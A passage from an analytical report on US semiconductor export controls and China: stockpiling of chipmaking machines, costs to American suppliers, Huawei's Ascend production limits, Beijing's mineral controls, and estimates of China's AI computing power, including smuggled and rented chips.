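Chinese factories had a strong reason to stockpile machines in the first half of 2023, because Japan announced its controls on 31 March but did not enforce them until 23 July, and the Dutch controls took effect later still. Any stockpiling would be a temporary effect of the controls, and exports should slump once they are in force.

The timing of the surge fits this explanation. Bonnet and colleagues found that the increase was small in the first months after a control and much larger after about eight months. Eight months after October 2022 is June 2023, just before the Japanese deadline. But the timing also fits an ordinary change of supplier, because a factory that can't buy an American machine needs time to choose, order and receive a Japanese one.

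*The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, by Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi, compares Japan's exports to China with its exports to 42 countries that did not need individual licences, and uses similar but unrestricted machinery as a further benchmark. Exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose significantly after the controls were announced, as stockpiling would predict. They also rose significantly once the controls were in force. This second rise is more informative, because earlier stockpiling should have left Chinese factories with less to buy.

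This is evidence against a simple rush to beat the deadline, but it is not conclusive. Japanese export statistics put all the relevant chipmaking machines under a single code, while the rules restricted 22 narrowly defined types within it. Exports of those types may have fallen sharply while exports of the other machines rose sharply. The researchers also used Chinese import figures, which divide the machines into ten codes, but these are still broader than the restricted types. Their Japanese data stop in December 2023, only five months after the controls began.

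Chinese factories could also have kept stockpiling after July because they had no reason to think the July list was the last. Bonnet and colleagues found a 74% increase in equipment exports associated with the November 2023 controls, compared with 28% for the October 2022 controls. They attribute the difference partly to a wider range of restricted products and partly to fear of further restrictions. But by their count, both rounds covered five equipment codes, so fear seems the better explanation, although BIS may have restricted more machines within each code.

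The decline in China's share of ASML's sales since 2024 suggests that some of the boom was temporary. Growing demand elsewhere would also lower China's share, so an end to stockpiling may not explain all of the decline.

### New factories and other explanations

China was also building chip factories under a long-standing industrial policy, and those factories would have needed machines even without US restrictions. Bonnet and colleagues' method cannot fully account for this demand. It adjusts for general growth in China's imports and for worldwide demand for each kind of machine, but not for a Chinese building boom that specifically increased demand for the restricted kinds.

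The 66% increase shrinks to about 37% after adjusting for changes in Chinese demand for each broader family of products. Much of the surge may therefore reflect Chinese demand for machinery in general, though a substantial effect remains.

American exports provide a rough cross-check, since Chinese factory building should have helped American toolmakers too. American equipment exports rose by an estimated 19%, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Taken at face value, this means American toolmakers apparently missed most of the growth seen by their competitors, whose exports rose 66%. Relative to American exports, other countries' exports rose about 40% (1.66 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 1.4). Chinese demand alone does not explain this gap, which is close to the 37% from the stricter test.

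Studies disagree about the direction of trade. Hayakawa and colleagues summarise earlier work by Hayakawa, which found that American controls reduced equipment exports to China from the United States and the Netherlands, but not from Japan. It also found that chip exports fell from South Korea but not from Taiwan. Bonnet and colleagues report nearly the reverse for Europe and Taiwan. The choice of period may explain part of the disagreement, because a study whose data ended before the middle of 2023 would have missed the surge. The Dutch result also depends heavily on one company, ASML, whose machines are so expensive that the timing of a few deliveries can change a month's figures.

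Some machines may have reached China indirectly. Countries other than the United States also increased their exports of the restricted kinds of equipment to Southeast Asia, by about half as much as they increased those exports to China. Bonnet and colleagues mention rerouting as a possibility but do not claim to have found it. Companies have been moving chip production to countries such as Malaysia, which would increase equipment exports to the region without any smuggling.

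### How the findings fit together

These results cover different kinds of controls, so they don't together show that Europeans replaced American companies that stopped selling to Chinese customers. The New York Fed researchers studied listings of particular companies, mostly before 2022 and in many industries. Bonnet and colleagues excluded listings and studied rules for chips and equipment. A European toolmaker that sold more in 2023 was not necessarily replacing an American company that had dropped a customer in 2019.

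Crosignani and colleagues examined companies outside the United States that already supplied a Chinese firm when BIS listed it. In allied countries, these suppliers' revenue grew by 14% to 17% relative to similar firms. Across all countries, the effect was much smaller and statistically weak. The figures cover total revenue, so some of the growth may have come from outside China, but the pattern is consistent with listed firms turning to foreign alternatives to American technology.

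Together, the studies are good evidence that trade moved away from American suppliers more than from foreign technology as a whole. Allied companies could legally take up this trade because of gaps in the Dutch, Japanese and American rules. Much of the growth was therefore in goods that no government had banned, which is consistent with a targeted restriction. For individual American companies, though, the result looks more like partial decoupling, because they also withdrew from customers BIS had not targeted.

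These data don't show what the US government intended. American companies lost harmless customers, while China imported more equipment overall and bought more from American allies. That outcome would disappoint a government that wanted decoupling as well as one that wanted only to deny China certain machines.

### What the controls cost suppliers

Crosignani and colleagues estimate that an affected American supplier's shares lost about 2.5% relative to the market in the 20 days after a listing. For the average supplier this meant $857 million of market value, and for all 156 suppliers in the share-price sample it comes to

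$857 million × 156 ≈ $134 billion

which the paper rounds down to $130 billion. This is a one-off change in what investors thought the companies were worth, added up over listings from 2010 to 2022, so it should not be confused with an annual loss of sales. The average also conceals a great deal. A loss of $857 million on a 2.5% fall implies a company worth about $34 billion, so a few giants probably account for much of the total. If one Chinese customer mattered less to them than to smaller suppliers, the total is too high.

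The *Journal of Financial Economics* published a later version of the study in January 2026. Its abstract still reports sizeable losses but no longer gives the $130 billion figure. It adds that rearranging their supply chains had drawbacks for Chinese firms, although they did it more quickly.

Company accounts also show that affected suppliers' revenue fell by about 8%, and their workforce by about 7%, relative to similar exporters. Banks lent them less, at higher interest rates and for shorter terms. Their capital spending did not fall significantly, which the researchers take as a sign that the suppliers still saw good long-term opportunities.

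These costs may be spreading to more of the economy. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* reports that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. The increase could come from longer control lists or from faster growth in exports of products already on them.

Supporters of the controls worry more about lost innovation than lost sales, since a policy that slowed American research would undermine its own purpose. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked for a slowdown in innovation at the 30 companies in the main American index of chip shares. It sorted the companies by what their managers had told investors about the controls, and compared the two years before each set of controls with the two years after.

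| | Affected companies | Unaffected companies |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending after the 2019 Huawei listing | About +30% | About +30% |
| Patent filings after the 2019 Huawei listing | +21% | +12% |
| Research spending after the October 2022 controls | +68% | +27% |

Patent figures for the second period were not yet available, because patent offices publish applications about 18 months after filing. CSIS also reviewed the companies' investor calls from after the Huawei listing and found no manager who said the controls had reduced innovation.

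The study's results make a collapse in research very unlikely, but they can't show that the controls did no harm. The October 2022 rules affected companies that made AI chips or the machines to produce them, just before demand for both rose sharply. If research spending at these companies would have grown by 90% without the controls, growth of 68% would be a considerable loss, even though it would still far exceed the growth at other companies. CSIS acknowledges that the AI boom may explain the growth, as may government subsidies, the companies' continued access to the best customers and suppliers, and their large profits.

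CSIS also chose its companies from the index's members as of September 2024, nearly two years after the main controls, so it would have missed any company that had shrunk too much to remain in the index. Managers also have reason to sound confident when talking to shareholders. Other research cited by Bonnet and colleagues found that American suppliers of restricted products did become less innovative.

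The New York Fed and CSIS results are compatible. A company can lose revenue and staff while protecting its research budget, particularly if it has large profits. The smaller suppliers in the New York Fed sample were probably less able to do this than the chip companies in the index.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gives a much larger estimate of the American chip industry's first-year loss, $77 billion (ITIF 2025). But its model assumes that the controls lead to full decoupling from the Chinese market, which has not happened. The estimate is therefore useful as a warning about the cost of a complete break, rather than as a measure of what the present controls have cost. If sales fell by 22% instead of disappearing, simple scaling would give a loss of about $17 billion. This is only a rough figure, because many of the chips that American companies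 sell to China never pass through an American port.

The effect of these losses on security depends partly on who gains from them. CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead* replies to Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study. It accepts that the controls cost American companies sales and profits, but argues that those companies' position relative to foreign competitors matters more, and that the real danger is foreign companies undercutting the controls and helping China catch up.

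By that standard, the controls did badly on chipmaking equipment in 2023 and early 2024. American toolmakers lost market share in China to competitors in allied countries, and China got more machines. AI chips differ because no allied company was ready to replace NVIDIA. NVIDIA's position in China depends mainly on how quickly Chinese companies can make substitutes.

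## How China replaces restricted hardware and uses controls of its own

Chinese customers and officials can separate the American and Chinese supply chains even where the United States permits trade. A company that loses access to one American part may replace the rest as a precaution, and the Chinese government can tell it to buy Chinese parts. Both have happened with AI chips. Chinese suppliers now sell about half the AI processors in their home market, but they still depend on foreign memory, machines and software to make them.

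### AI processors

NVIDIA remains the largest single seller of AI chips in China, narrowly ahead of Huawei. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports estimates by the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. NVIDIA shipped 678,000 accelerators there, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Together with Huawei, these four had 47%.

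It is unclear which NVIDIA chips IDC counted. Few can have been H200s, since the Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that "very few" had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The total may include H20s, weaker models and smuggled chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Jensen Huang has put NVIDIA's share in China at zero. That is hard to reconcile with IDC's figures unless he meant only the company's own sales of its leading AI chips.

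Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs 2,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI. This gives it a TPP of 2,000 × 4 = 8,000, more than three times the H20's and about half the H200's. Lutnick's plan to keep China dependent on American chips works only if the US allows exports of a chip that beats the best Chinese one. The H20 is now slower at arithmetic than the Ascend 950, while the H200 is still faster.

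Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. By IDC's count, Huawei shipped about 572,000 in the first half of 2026, so it would have to ship 928,000 in the second half, 62% more, to reach that total. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports that Huawei's own target for 2026 was up to 1.6 million dies, including some already in stock. Huawei's recent chips use two dies each, so the target amounts to about 800,000 chips, well below Epoch AI's estimate. Cambricon seems to be well behind the target of 500,000 chips for the year that Tom's Hardware reported. Its 5% share of a market of about two million chips comes to only 100,000 in six months.

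Customers who switch to Huawei's chips also have to replace NVIDIA's CUDA software with Huawei's CANN. Epoch AI says DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to NVIDIA. CANN may improve as more developers use it and report its faults, so any rule that pushes Chinese developers towards Ascend could also help Huawei fix it.

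### Fabrication

Huawei's earlier output relied heavily on foreign factories. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, that found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that Huawei's stock of TSMC dies would run out within nine months. Huawei now depends much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry.

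SMIC's process produces more faulty dies than TSMC's, which affects how Huawei designs its chips. A simple model puts the share of working dies at

e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. Suppose D is 0.2. A die of 665 mm², the approximate size in the 910C, works 26% of the time, while one of 400 mm², as in the 950, works 45% of the time. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies for this reason.

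The same invented defect rate gives a rough estimate of how many wafers Huawei needs. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 mm². If 45% of them work, each wafer yields 64 good dies, enough for 32 chips with two dies each. To make 1.5 million chips, Huawei would need about 47,000 wafers a year, or 3,900 a month. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026. Even if only half as many dies worked, Huawei would need about 13% of that capacity. Phone processors and Cambricon's chips also need some of it.

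SMIC limits the quality of Huawei's chips more than their number. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for NVIDIA's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of fabrication to final packaging, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC. Slow production makes faults slower to find and correct, though it does not in itself reduce yearly output.

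### Memory

High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates the mix for 2026 as follows.

| Memory | Ascend chips | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese firms can supply | 750,000 | 50% |
| Foreign HBM from stockpiles and 2025 smuggling | 430,000 | 29% |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 16% |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 5% |

About a third of the chips therefore still need foreign memory, and much of that memory comes from a stockpile that Huawei can't legally replenish. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of HBM before the American controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026.

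ChangXin, also known as CXMT, is the main Chinese replacement. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that at the end of 2025 it devoted about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month to HBM, or 2%. They expect about 30,000 of 350,000 by the end of 2026, or 9%. Many of those wafers go to waste. The estimate assumes that 35% of the memory dies work and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly, so the overall yield is

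0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 25%

ChangXin also has a commercial reason to avoid HBM. Ordinary memory brought in about 99% of its 2025 revenue, and a wafer yields more than three times as many bits of ordinary memory as of HBM. A worldwide shortage has made ordinary memory more profitable than ChangXin's HBM. HBM does not appear in the company's share prospectus. Wang and colleagues still expect government pressure to lead ChangXin to use 100,000 wafers a month for HBM in 2028.

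Even so, they think Chinese chip designers would choose foreign HBM if they could get it. Some apparently get it by importing partly assembled modules from third countries, removing the memory and repackaging it beside Chinese processors.

### Machines and design software

China has made less progress with chipmaking machines. In 2023 Chinese toolmakers supplied 9.6% by value of the equipment that factories in China bought, according to Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* for CSIS. The report also cites an estimate of 15% from Bernstein. Nearly all of the Chinese equipment was for older kinds of chip. A 2015 Chinese government roadmap had set much higher targets, including a 50% domestic share of equipment for 90–32-nanometre processes by 2020 and Chinese-made immersion lithography machines by 2025.

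Chinese factories also continued to buy American machines, though many came from outside the United States. Allen reports that sales in China by Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA were 1.1 times exports of such machines from the United States in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024. The three companies' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere throughout the period. Applied Materials and KLA have factories in Singapore, so part of the 94% rise that Bonnet and colleagues found in Singapore's equipment exports to China may have been shipments by American companies. American toolmakers therefore probably lost less market share than those customs figures suggest.

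Industry sources told CSIS that some Chinese customers were requiring foreign toolmakers to remove US citizens from the supply chains for their orders. A European company could therefore lose orders for using American engineers, even where BIS allows the work.

Chinese chip designers could still lose access to American design software. China's largest supplier, Empyrean, offers tools for many kinds of chip, but designers of advanced processors still rely heavily on the three leading foreign suppliers. The United States restricted sales of this software from May to July 2025, which showed designers how quickly they could lose these suppliers.

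### Replacing American technology and working around it

Yangtze Memory, which makes storage chips, is an early example of designing out. According to a Nikkei Asia report that Allen cites, it began a campaign in 2019 to remove American technology from its production, with more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers working on it full time. No significant US control applied to Yangtze Memory then, so it was acting out of fear of future controls.

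Huawei designs around its shortage of HBM by using slower memory in some chips. Memory speed matters less when a model is processing a prompt than when it is generating an answer, so Huawei sells one version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, for processing prompts and saves its HBM for another that is better at generating answers. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, a type common in phones, because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM.

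Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. NVIDIA's standard rack links 72 chips, and each can reach any other at full speed. Huawei plans systems of 8,192 chips, but messages between distant chips must pass through shared links that can become congested. These systems should work best when programmers can keep most traffic between neighbouring chips.

In *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, CSIS's William Reinsch argues that advanced packaging could let several weaker chips together match or exceed the best single chip. His examples are Yangtze Memory's method of bonding two wafers together and the Jasminer X4, a cryptocurrency chip that stacks processor circuits on memory. But NVIDIA can use the same methods in its AI chips, with better components. Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits in its Ascend chips from 2030, while Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to do so in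 2028 with much denser circuits.

Designing around a restricted product probably separates supply chains more permanently than designing it out. A factory that has swapped an American etching tool for a similar Chinese one may be able to switch back. But Huawei can't just put Korean HBM in a chip whose connections it designed for other memory. It would have to redesign the chip, and its customers might have to adapt their software.

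### Beijing's limits on American chips

China began to discourage purchases of NVIDIA's chips soon after the United States allowed the company to resume selling the H20 there. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in the H20, and NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors. According to the *Financial Times*, the regulator told large technology companies in September to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip NVIDIA had adapted for China.

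Reuters reported in November 2025 that China had issued broader guidance requiring new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. This guidance is closer to decoupling than anything in the American chip rules of 2022, because it excludes chips for being foreign, regardless of how powerful they are or what the data centre does. It still leaves privately funded data centres free to buy foreign chips.

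BIS made export licences for the H200 possible in January 2026, but that same month Chinese customs officials told shipping agents that the chip could not enter the country, according to Reuters. Beijing partly eased the block in the summer by granting import licences case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000.

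Washington had apparently licensed up to 100,000 H200s for each company, but most had to stay outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, they had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 would need up to 70 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling.

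In August, NVIDIA still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in a single quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*), or about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

The sales then stopped, and this time Beijing was not the obvious cause. On 17 November NVIDIA's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would no longer sell the H200 in China. NVIDIA also announced a board committee on export controls and national security that day. The halt came days after Huang stepped down and a day after BIS announced its rule on rented computing (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The American licences had not required NVIDIA to stop, so the halt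 looks like over-compliance, or at least an attempt to calm Congress.

Beijing's behaviour makes sense if it wants Chinese companies to have enough good chips to stay competitive, but not so many that they stop buying from Huawei. A protected market gives Huawei and SMIC a reason to invest, but leaves some AI developers with worse chips in the meantime. ByteDance and Tencent took H200s as soon as they could, which suggests that their preferences differ from the government's.

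### China's controls on minerals

China's strongest means of retaliation is restricting the supply of raw materials. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Manufacturers need some of these metals for powerful magnets in electric cars, missiles and factory machinery. China expanded its controls on these and other minerals in stages.

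| Start | Control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for exports of gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, related technology, and foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

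Beijing imposed its December 2024 ban a day after BIS announced controls on high-bandwidth memory. Its October 2025 measures went further and copied the American method of controlling goods made abroad. A foreign product would have needed a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. For the hypothetical $50 million Dutch machine described earlier, that threshold is $50,000 of rare earths, while the usual American threshold of 25% is $12.5 million of controlled American content. Beijing also planned to review applications case by case for rare earths used to make processors at 14 nanometres or below or memory with at least 256 layers. These thresholds resemble those in BIS's definition of advanced-node chips.

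Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce at the end of October 2025. From 10 November, Beijing suspended its October export controls for a year and Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule. Beijing also suspended its ban on mineral exports to the United States until 27 November 2026. Exporters still need the licences that Beijing introduced in April 2025 for seven rare earths.

The two governments extended the truce by two months on 9 November 2026, a day before the first deadline. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) lists industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology among the goods covered. Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) link the extension to the leaders' diplomacy.

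BIS announced its rule on rented computing a week later. China's foreign ministry said the rule went against the two sides' "common understandings", according to Xinhua. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures only if the United States insisted on going its own way, Global Times reported. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. They left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

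Five days after the summit, the commerce ministry also extended the suspension of the mineral ban (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) describes this as an effort to avoid escalation. The ban would have returned if Beijing had done nothing, so its actions were milder than its protest over the chip rule. The short extensions also let Beijing reconsider in January, when it will know more about how BIS applies the rule and what Congress has done with the MATCH Act.

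Beijing uses these controls largely as bargaining tools, suspending and renewing them as trade talks proceed. Like US chip controls, they risk driving buyers to other suppliers. A carmaker that has run short of magnets has a reason to pay more for a supplier outside China.

### Did the controls cause China's drive for self-reliance?

Researchers at CSIS disagree about how much export controls have driven China's efforts to replace American technology. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, the think tank's series on designing out, argues that the controls "accelerated and scaled" those efforts. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American toolmakers that stand to lose sales, funded the series. Allen's study, which RAND funded, argues that China's efforts began before the controls and that no change in American policy would now persuade China to give them up.

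Reinsch and Allen partly agree. Reinsch, who co-wrote the first report in the series, accepts that the controls did not change China's policy, and Allen accepts that they made Chinese leaders and companies keener to replace American goods. But Allen argues that wanting to replace a machine does not make China able to do it. Their positions still imply different conclusions about what should have happened.

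| | If controls sped up substitution | If self-reliance came first |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Projects multiply after the controls of 2018 and later | Targets and major projects predate 2018 |
| Spending | Research budgets grow faster after each round of controls | Budgets grow quickly throughout, with no jump |
| Market share | Chinese firms gain most where controls are tightest | Chinese firms gain most where the technology is easiest |

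The timing mostly supports Allen. China's 2006 science plan already called for self-sufficiency in chips, and the 2015 roadmap set deadlines for replacing foreign machines. The city of Hefei helped launch ChangXin in 2016, funding about 80% of the first phase, and state investors kept supporting it through nearly a decade of losses. But American action added urgency. In April 2018 Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American chips, and Xi treated this as a reason to pursue self-reliance more aggressively. Yangtze Memory's campaign began the next year.

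Allen's example of the Chinese toolmaker Naura is weaker than it looks. He notes that Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the Biden administration's controls. But that was after the action against ZTE and the listings of Huawei and SMIC, so the support could equally be a response to earlier American controls.

Allen added up the research budgets of eight listed Chinese toolmakers. The total grew very fast after 2015, but its percentage growth slowed somewhat after 2021, which does not fit the simple explanation that the 2022 controls caused a boom. However, percentage growth tends to fall as budgets get larger. An increase from $1 billion to $1.4 billion is smaller in percentage terms than one from $100 million to $150 million (40% versus 50%), but it adds eight times as much money. The figures also omit Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which do not publish accounts.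 Huawei has faced tighter controls than almost any other Chinese company, so the missing budgets may be the ones that grew most in response.

The market evidence is mixed. In AI processors, where American controls are tight, NVIDIA's shipments fell by 44% in a year while Huawei's rose by up to 90%. This supports the CSIS series, although Beijing's own purchasing rules account for part of the shift. In high-bandwidth memory, a year after Washington restricted it, ChangXin was still using only 2% of its wafers to make it. Allen also points out that China came to dominate solar cells without any American controls on the equipment to make them. That shows controls are not necessary for Chinese success, but solar cells are much easier to make than advanced chips, so the example is weak evidence of how controls affect a harder industry.

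The effect of export controls on Chinese AI chip sales depends on whether demand or production capacity limits those sales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese firms could make 2 million AI chips a year, but customers want only 500,000 because NVIDIA's are better. The United States then bans NVIDIA's chips, which raises demand for Chinese ones to 3 million, and restricts chipmaking machines and memory, which cuts Chinese capacity to 1.5 million. Chinese firms' sales triple to 1.5 million even though their capacity has fallen by a quarter. In this example, the controls create a market for Chinese chips, as the CSIS series argues, and also make those chips harder to produce, as Allen argues.

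In 2026, Huawei appears to have plenty of customers but too little memory. Chinese toolmakers were held back by the quality of their machines. Their customers wanted to replace American equipment, but the toolmakers could not yet offer good enough substitutes, so stronger demand alone could not raise their market share very far. A New York Fed study found that Chinese firms rearranged their supply chains faster than their American suppliers did, but it is easier to switch quickly where a usable substitute already exists.

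The H200 episode is a rough test of what happens when Washington relaxes a control. If American restrictions were the main reason for buying Chinese chips, demand for NVIDIA's should have recovered quickly in 2026. ByteDance and Tencent did want NVIDIA's chips, but Beijing kept nearly all of them out for more than half a year. That fits Allen's view that American concessions will not change Beijing's goal. A supporter of the CSIS series could reply that three years of controls had made Beijing distrustful, and that one concession, which Washington could withdraw at any time, was too little to restore its trust.

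## How far the controls have limited China's AI computing and models

A targeted restriction works if the rival has less of the controlled capability than it would otherwise have had. The computing power available to Chinese developers from all sources, and the models they have built with it, are better measures of this than NVIDIA's falling share of the Chinese market, because a company that stops buying NVIDIA's chips may be renting them in Malaysia instead.

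### Adding up China's computing power

Researchers usually count computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed on 8-bit numbers. An H20 counts as 0.15 and a B200, from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, as about 2.5. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, mostly from chips sold by the end of 2025.

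| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Company filings and sales data |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million | Simulation based on reported cases and an earlier estimate |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Reported shipments, converted chip by chip |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Simulation based on known data centres, plus an allowance for unknown ones |
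| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | Sum of the four |

The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high figures. The true 90% range should be narrower, unless all four estimates are wrong in the same direction.

Legal purchases are the best-documented part of China's AI computing power. Nearly half of the legally purchased computing power came from about 1.5 million H20s, and a quarter came from H800s, which NVIDIA could sell for only a year. Rented chips are the largest and least certain part, and the big American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers. The estimate for rented chips is at least possible, because *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates that about 9 million H100-equivalents were available to rent worldwide, and Chinese companies would have been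 renting about 11% of them.

ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are much use for training large models, because of the delay in sending data between China and a distant data centre. That reason is unconvincing, since the heavy data traffic in a training run stays inside the data centre. BIS evidently thinks Chinese companies can train models abroad, or it would have had little reason to write its November 2026 rule.

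ChinaTalk also estimated the total from the computing that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and again got about 2.8 million. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports a lower official figure for June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s, and a forecast of just over a million for the end of that year. ChinaTalk's figures for chips inside China add up to 1.8 million. Some owners may not report smuggled chips, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat data on China's computing as a lower bound.

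These estimates leave out most of 2026. The licensed H200s that NVIDIA sold add about 80,000. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output for the year at 880,000 H100-equivalents, and other Chinese chipmakers might add 130,000 if they keep up their pace from the first half. For smuggled chips, Nanos and colleagues see at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in 2026. If all of it went on servers with eight B200s at $400,000 each, it paid for 220,000 chips, equal to 550,000 H100s. In millions, the new total is

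2.84 + 0.08 + 0.88 + 0.13 + 0.55 ≈ 4.5

This figure is rough. It probably understates rented capacity, which is held at its 2025 level. It also counts every chip Huawei makes this year as already installed, which overstates the total. Smuggled and rented chips make up 45% of it. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, similarly puts their share at almost half.

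### Comparing the total with American capacity

At the end of 2025, Chinese developers could use about 14% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA alone to produce another 23 million in 2026. Even without other companies' chips, the world total would then pass 43 million. China's share would fall to about 10%, even though its computing power would grow to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

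Published figures for China's share of the world's AI computing power differ mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Smuggled chips add about 3 percentage points and smaller Chinese brands about 1, which brings the share close to the 10% that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives for chips that have ended up in China since 2022. Rented chips add another 5 points. *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share at 72%, about seven times China's 10%. Some of the American chips are rented to Chinese users, so the gap in computing power available to each country's developers is a little smaller.

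China's position is better for running models than these figures suggest, because H100-equivalents measure arithmetic and not memory bandwidth. The 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100s by arithmetic. By memory bandwidth they equal

1.5 million × 4,000 ÷ 3,350 ≈ 1.8 million

H100s, eight times as many.

The number of chips a developer can use together matters for training. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

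### How many restricted chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 480,000 of them arrived in 2025, three times as many as in 2024.

Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate how much AI computing power had been smuggled into China. For the first, it added up alleged cases of diversion, which totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled the result up for undiscovered cases to get 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by the estimated sales of each to get 700,000. The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is discovered, which Epoch AI assumed was about a quarter, with a range of 10% to 80%. It based this assumption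 partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be easier or harder to hide than chip smuggling.

Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total. US prosecutors accuse several employees of the American server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors say most of the front company's orders went to China, but they specifically trace only $510 million of servers, from two months in 2025. The other case is Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, but NVIDIA counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may not all be in China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

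Other prosecutions involve far fewer chips. One, involving about 1,800 H100s, ended in a plea deal. In Singapore, prosecutors have charged three men in a case involving $390 million of servers, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*.

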